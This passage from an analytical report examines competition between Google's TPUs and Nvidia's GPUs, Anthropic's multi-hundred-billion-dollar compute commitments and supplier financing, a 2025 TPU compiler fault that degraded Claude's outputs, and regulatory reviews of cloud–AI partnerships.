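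TorchTPU weakens CUDA's hold on ordinary users, who rarely write CUDA code but depend on libraries that require it. Models still need tuning, and the most demanding operations require routines written for the TPU. According to Ibarra and colleagues, a model whose dimensions fit the chip's large multiplier arrays takes weeks to prepare, while a model that fits poorly, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, needs new low-level routines before it can run as well on a TPU as on a GPU. New open models also still tend to work on Nvidia's chips from the day of release, which Google had not yet achieved with TPUs.

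### Nvidia's share, sales and prices

Nvidia still had a large lead when Google began selling hardware. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025 Nvidia's chips provided 65% of the world's cumulative AI computing power and Google's 18%. Because these shares include chips from earlier years, Google could win a much larger part of new orders in 2026 before they changed much. Nvidia's share can also fall while its sales rise, if the market grows fast enough.

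Nvidia's revenue rose 103% from a year earlier to $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, and its data center revenue rose 110% to $107.6 billion. The company expected about $130 billion in revenue in the next quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That quarter has an extra week, so the forecast implies that revenue per week will grow only about 4% from the previous quarter.

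Nvidia's sales grew more slowly among the customers most likely to have their own chips. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing, divides data center revenue into $60.1 billion from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses. The second group's purchases rose 195%, which means the hyperscalers' rose about 70%. One would expect this gap if Google, Amazon and others were meeting more of their needs with their own chips. But the hyperscalers are still buying much more from Nvidia than they did a year earlier, and the smaller customers may have grown faster only because they started from a lower base.

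OpenAI's plans also suggest that it would use TPUs in addition to Nvidia's chips. In August Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that OpenAI had committed to spending roughly $600 billion on Nvidia servers through 2030. He put OpenAI's existing and planned Nvidia systems at about 12 gigawatts, with a possible expansion to 16. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google’s Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026) presents the TPU purchase as a way to add computing power quickly. Huang had an interest in announcing a large number, and OpenAI's plans could change before 2030, but there is no sign that it intends to stop buying Nvidia's chips.

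Nvidia answers its competitors by arguing that its chips can do more kinds of work. "Nvidia is unlike any other accelerator", Huang said in November 2025, according to Benzinga's *Nvidia Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). He argued that its GPUs excel in every phase of AI, from training to inference, and are also good at scientific simulation and computer graphics. This is a strong argument for a cloud company with many kinds of customers, but it matters less to an AI laboratory that will fill a data center with language models for five years. Huang has since stepped down, and the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November 2026 that Nvidia's "momentum is real" and that its newest generation, Vera Rubin, was off to "an explosive start".

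The September benchmark is also out of date, because it compared Ironwood with the Nvidia generation before Vera Rubin. By November, Nvidia's customers, including Google Cloud, were receiving Vera Rubin systems. Ibarra and colleagues predict that the TPU 8i will be competitive with them.

Even with a better chip, Google could not quickly take the market from Nvidia, because it cannot get enough chips. Google's and Nvidia's chips both need high-bandwidth memory, which only a few companies make, and TSMC's advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. Nvidia raised its supply commitments from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, securing capacity that competitors might otherwise use. Pichai said in April that Cloud revenue would have been higher if Google had been able to meet demand, and in July that hardware sales would depend on supply and on what Google needed for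 its own models. While demand for chips exceeds supply, Google can sell TPUs without necessarily reducing Nvidia's sales.

TPUs may affect Nvidia's prices sooner than its sales, but Nvidia had not lost its pricing power by the fall of 2026. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its products, was 74.8% in the October quarter, slightly higher than a year earlier. Nvidia expects 71 to 72% in the next quarter. Lower prices could cause such a drop, but so could more expensive memory or the cost of starting production of a new generation of products.

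Nvidia also has a lot of room to cut prices. The total cost of using a B300 would have to fall by about a third to match Ironwood's at 100 tokens a second per user. Hardware makes up roughly 70% of the cost of an AI data center, so Nvidia would have to cut its price by about half. It spends about $25 to make what it sells for $100, so at $50 it would still have a gross margin of 50%. Nowak assumes a gross margin of only 30% on Google's TPU sales, so Google would sell at a loss if it cut prices by more than 30%. A price war would hurt Nvidia's shareholders badly, but Google could not easily win it.

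Nvidia can also compete without changing its list price. It has invested tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI, Parekh writes, and in August it promised over $100 billion in credit support for a planned OpenAI data center in Ohio that will use only Nvidia chips. Such support lowers the customer's borrowing costs and leaves Nvidia with part of the risk of default. It works much like a discount but does not reduce Nvidia's reported gross margin.

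## What Anthropic owes its suppliers, and who controls the computing power

On April 6, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced what it called its most significant computing commitment so far, an agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of TPU capacity that will start coming online in 2027. Broadcom put the amount at about 3.5 gigawatts in a securities filing, on top of the one gigawatt planned for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom expands Anthropic deal to 3.5GW of Google TPU capacity from 2027*. Broadcom also disclosed that Anthropic's use of the new capacity depends on its continued commercial success, a condition that Anthropic had not mentioned.

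At the general estimate of $35 billion of chips per gigawatt, the chips for 3.5 gigawatts would cost more than $120 billion. Anthropic's revenue was then running at about $30 billion a year, so it needed outside money, and its two suppliers provided some of it. In March, Google agreed to buy shares in Anthropic and signed a new cloud contract with it, and a loan from Broadcom took effect on March 31. Anthropic published the terms in its October S-1 filing, which it updated three times in November.

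### What Anthropic has promised to pay

| Supplier | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | Cloud computing, April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | Cloud computing, May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Cloud computing, November 2026 to mid-2033 |
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Rent for equipment |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Nvidia-based capacity into 2029, unless either side cancels |
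| Google and others | $125 to $150 billion (estimate) | Further TPU capacity, for delivery from 2028 to 2031 |

The amounts for Google, Amazon and Microsoft are minimums that Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity. They total $276.2 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). If Anthropic spent only $100 billion with Google by July 2033, it would still have to pay the remaining $21.3 billion, subject to certain adjustments. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic can end these contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach. It can also cancel any capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

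The Broadcom figure comes from *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). The estimate in the table's last row is much less certain than the other figures. Anthropic's TPU payments from 2028 will depend on prices, how much capacity Anthropic receives and whether certain conditions are met, so the company leaves the estimate out of its total obligations. The April agreement may also cover some of this capacity.

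Even without it, Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations came to $900.9 billion in the November 10 amendment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Nearly all of this is for computing. About $213.8 billion of the total is not firm, because it depends on suppliers' financing, buildings or approvals, or comes with a right to cancel (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Amended*, 2026).

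Anthropic can easily pay the $70.7 billion it owes in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments on that date, and it raised about $117 billion more by selling shares in November. After the first year, the bills grow to an average of about $117 billion a year, because Anthropic expects to incur a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, which leaves about $381 billion for the remaining 39 months. Its third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion is equivalent to $68 billion a year. Revenue rose 47% in that quarter, and two more quarters of such growth would lift annualized revenue above the average yearly bill, but Anthropic expects growth to slow.

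Anthropic's customers have not made similar promises. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, and many can cut back or leave at short notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments, which would pass some of the risk on to them.

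### Suppliers as investors and lenders

Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under the March agreement and promised to invest up to $20 billion more through December 2030. It invested about half of the additional money in November, in a private share sale alongside Anthropic's public offering, so $10 billion remains (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Broadcom, Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Micron and an affiliate of TSMC also took part in the private sale, which raised $26.0 billion at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026).

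Critics call such arrangements circular because a supplier's investment can come back to it as sales. Google's two purchases in 2026 equal about a sixth of the minimum that Anthropic owes Google, so Anthropic has to find most of the money elsewhere. The conditions on the remaining $10 billion may matter more, because Google can defer paying some of it if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Anthropic says it has always exceeded the targets, but if its sales fell short, it could lose access to this money while still owing Google the minimum payments.

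Broadcom's loan is more directly circular. Broadcom leases equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary, which owes rent every quarter. Instead of paying in cash, Anthropic can give Broadcom notes, or promises to pay later, for up to $42 billion in total. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the notes normally carry 9% annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter.

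A quarter's interest is 2.25%. If Anthropic covered $1 billion of rent with a note, it would owe $1.0225 billion after three months. The next quarter's interest would apply to the larger sum, and after a year the debt would be $1.093 billion. Five years have 20 quarters, so the debt would then be

$1 billion × 1.0225²⁰ ≈ $1.56 billion.

At the 13% rate for notes that Anthropic issues while in breach of the agreement, it would be about $1.90 billion. The loan lets Anthropic use chips before it has earned the money for them, but makes those chips much more expensive if Anthropic takes a long time to repay.

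Broadcom takes a large risk too. It guarantees $29 billion of the debt that the leasing company took on to buy the first TPU racks for Anthropic (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could lose money as a landlord, lender, guarantor and shareholder at once. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that Broadcom's loan to it creates potential conflicts of interest (Dina, 2026, *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*).

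The suppliers' shares give them almost no say in how Anthropic is run. They hold Class N stock, which has the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but no vote except where the law requires one, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The founders control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and a trust that Anthropic set up to protect its public mission elects four of the seven directors.

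Google owned 13.4% of Anthropic after the offering, before a small dilution from extra shares. Its agreement caps the stake at 14.99%, and any investment above that becomes a note instead of shares. Google can waive the cap, so it is a weak safeguard for Anthropic. Amazon has the same right and now owns 14.6% despite a 12% cap. Google's lack of voting rights protects Anthropic better. Google's influence comes mainly from its contracts, which determine when money and chips arrive.

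### How easily Anthropic can switch suppliers

Anthropic now runs its models on four families of chips, having added AMD's GPUs to the three it used in 2025. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company has spent years building software that assigns each job to suitable hardware. If Google raised its prices, Anthropic could threaten to place its next order with Amazon or Nvidia, which a lab limited to one kind of chip could not do. Google also needs Anthropic as a customer if it wants to establish TPUs outside its own company.

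This helps Anthropic most with new contracts. Once it has committed to a minimum spend with Google, moving work from TPUs to Trainium saves money only if it would otherwise have spent more than that minimum.

The contracts with SpaceXAI, the AI subsidiary of Elon Musk's SpaceX, are more flexible. Anthropic signed them between May and October 2026 for computing capacity on Nvidia chips, and expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all of it is available. Either company can give 90 days' notice to end one agreement from January 2027 and the other from March, so Anthropic could end both by the end of May.

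SpaceX can leave just as easily. Musk wrote in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the original contract to be short (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). At full delivery, Anthropic would pay SpaceXAI more than twice the average annual minimum it owes Google. Anthropic would struggle to replace that much capacity in three months because much of what it has ordered elsewhere arrives later.

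Short contracts are easier to leave, but so far they have also cost Anthropic more. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, about half of its computing and infrastructure costs. Anthropic said this capacity cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts, and named it as a main cause of its $567 million operating loss, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

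Anthropic's longer-term plan is Anthropic Direct, a program to set up data centers for its exclusive use. Partners find the land and power and run the buildings, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment. The rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest, though this total probably overlaps with the Broadcom leases. Anthropic expects the program to provide a growing share of its capacity and to save money over time.

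Such sites make Anthropic less dependent on cloud companies for space and electricity. But if they use TPUs, as the sites Fluidstack is equipping do, Anthropic would still depend on Google to design the next generation of chips and maintain the software that runs on them.

### The compiler fault of 2025

Supporting several kinds of chip takes a lot of engineering and creates more ways for a model to go wrong. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published in September 2025, gives a detailed example. It explains why some of Claude's answers had become worse that August.

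A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software picks from the most likely ones. Sorting the whole vocabulary for every token is slow, especially when the model is spread over many chips, so Anthropic used a faster, approximate operation on TPUs to find the most likely tokens.

Anthropic's models calculated token probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the relevant part of the TPU natively uses 32-bit numbers, so Google's XLA compiler converted some steps to 32 bits to make them faster. Two steps that should have agreed on the most likely token could then disagree, and that token sometimes disappeared from the list of candidates. Anthropic had noticed the disappearing tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround.

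In August 2025 Anthropic's engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary. But the workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in the compiler. For some batch sizes and model settings, the approximate operation returned completely wrong candidates. Whether this happened depended on which other operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same question could get a good answer one time and a bad one the next.

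Anthropic rolled back the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for other models later. It then switched to an exact search with 32-bit numbers, which was slightly slower, and worked with Google's compiler team on a fix. The investigation took longer because two other faults were degrading answers at the same time. One was a wrong setting on TPU servers that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other sent some requests to servers meant for longer texts. Users on different platforms saw different symptoms, so their reports did not point to a single cause.

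The damage was temporary, and a company that used only Nvidia's chips could also have compiler faults. But Anthropic has to check that Claude gives equally good answers on every platform, and check again whenever it changes the model or the serving software. Anthropic's skill with TPUs makes them cheap for it to use, but it still depends on Google, because it could avoid the faulty operation on its own but needed Google to repair the compiler.

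### Buying from competitors

Anthropic warns investors about this dependence in the S-1. It writes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", as quoted in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). They could "prioritize their own compute needs" when chips are scarce, or learn about Anthropic's business and computing needs and use that knowledge to compete with it. In the first nine months of 2026, most of Anthropic's computing capacity came from a handful of suppliers, and 44% of its revenue came from sales through the three companies' cloud marketplaces.

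Companies list every plausible risk in this part of a filing, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The warnings are therefore not evidence that any supplier has mistreated Anthropic. Zinner makes the same point about the suppliers' contractual rights. But the danger is real, because Google reportedly withheld its best chips in 2025 from OpenAI, a competitor in which it had no stake comparable to its stake in Anthropic.

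Anthropic also depends on Google far more than Google depends on Anthropic. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google averages about $16.5 billion a year over the contract. That is about 4% of Alphabet's revenue, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), and about 24% of Anthropic's at its third-quarter pace. Alphabet could lose Anthropic as a customer and remain highly profitable, while Anthropic could not quickly replace its TPUs. Dependence is more balanced with Broadcom and SpaceX, whose contracts with Anthropic have a yearly value equal to 39% and 63% of their revenue, respectively.

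Having several suppliers gives Anthropic bargaining power when it orders new capacity, but little power to change existing orders. It is in a stronger position than a lab with one supplier, but a weaker one than Google, which designs its own chips and controls many of the data centers they run in.

### Owning chips and using them

Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch counts chips in H100-equivalents, which measure each chip's power relative to Nvidia's H100. Google owned about a quarter of the total. TPUs made up 18% of the world's computing power, so Google must also have owned many GPUs.

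These figures count hardware by owner, but other companies use much of it. When Anthropic rents a TPU in Google's cloud, the chip counts as Google's, even if it runs only Claude for five years. Labs such as Anthropic therefore use far more computing power than they own, while the hyperscalers use only part of theirs for their own models.

The customer decides what the chips do during a contract, but the owner decides who gets them afterward and at what price, and bears the loss if they become obsolete sooner than expected. Long contracts limit the owner's power. If Google has promised capacity to Anthropic until July 2033, it cannot simply take it back for Gemini before then, and it has to deliver that capacity to earn the revenue.

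Google designed the Ironwood TPU racks at Fluidstack's sites, a financing company owns them, and Anthropic uses them. If Google sells more TPU hardware in this way, the hyperscalers' share of ownership could fall even as more AI developers depend on a chip that Google designs. Ownership data alone would then make computing power look less concentrated than it is.

While chips are scarce, every TPU that Google supplies to Anthropic leaves one fewer for Gemini. Google also helps a competitor build better models, some of which will take customers from Gemini. Pichai's remark that hardware sales depend on Google's own needs suggests that the company takes these drawbacks into account.

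In return, Google gets revenue, larger production runs and a share of Anthropic's success. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, before its shares rose further. At that valuation, Google's 13.4% stake would be worth about $129 billion. That is more than the $121.3 billion Anthropic has promised to Google Cloud, only part of which will be profit. Google would damage its own investment if it withheld chips Anthropic needed, but it may still put Gemini first if it believes leading in AI is worth more than the stake.

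### Competition reviews

In November 2024, before the partnership reached this size, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided not to open a full merger investigation into it. The authority found that Google had not gained "material influence" over Anthropic, the minimum British law requires for treating a partnership as a merger.

In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of Google's and Amazon's partnerships with Anthropic and Microsoft's with OpenAI. They reported that the AI developers had to spend much of the investment on the investor's own cloud. They warned that such deals could limit other companies' access to computing power and skilled engineers, make it harder for AI developers to change suppliers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about their partners. The study did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

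Two months later, in its case over Google's search monopoly, the Justice Department dropped its proposal to make Google sell its AI investments and asked instead for advance notice of future ones.

The British decision depended on Google's influence over Anthropic, and Google still has no votes. The American study dealt more with dependence, which has grown considerably since. The study predates Anthropic's order for a million TPUs and its promise to pay Google $121.3 billion.
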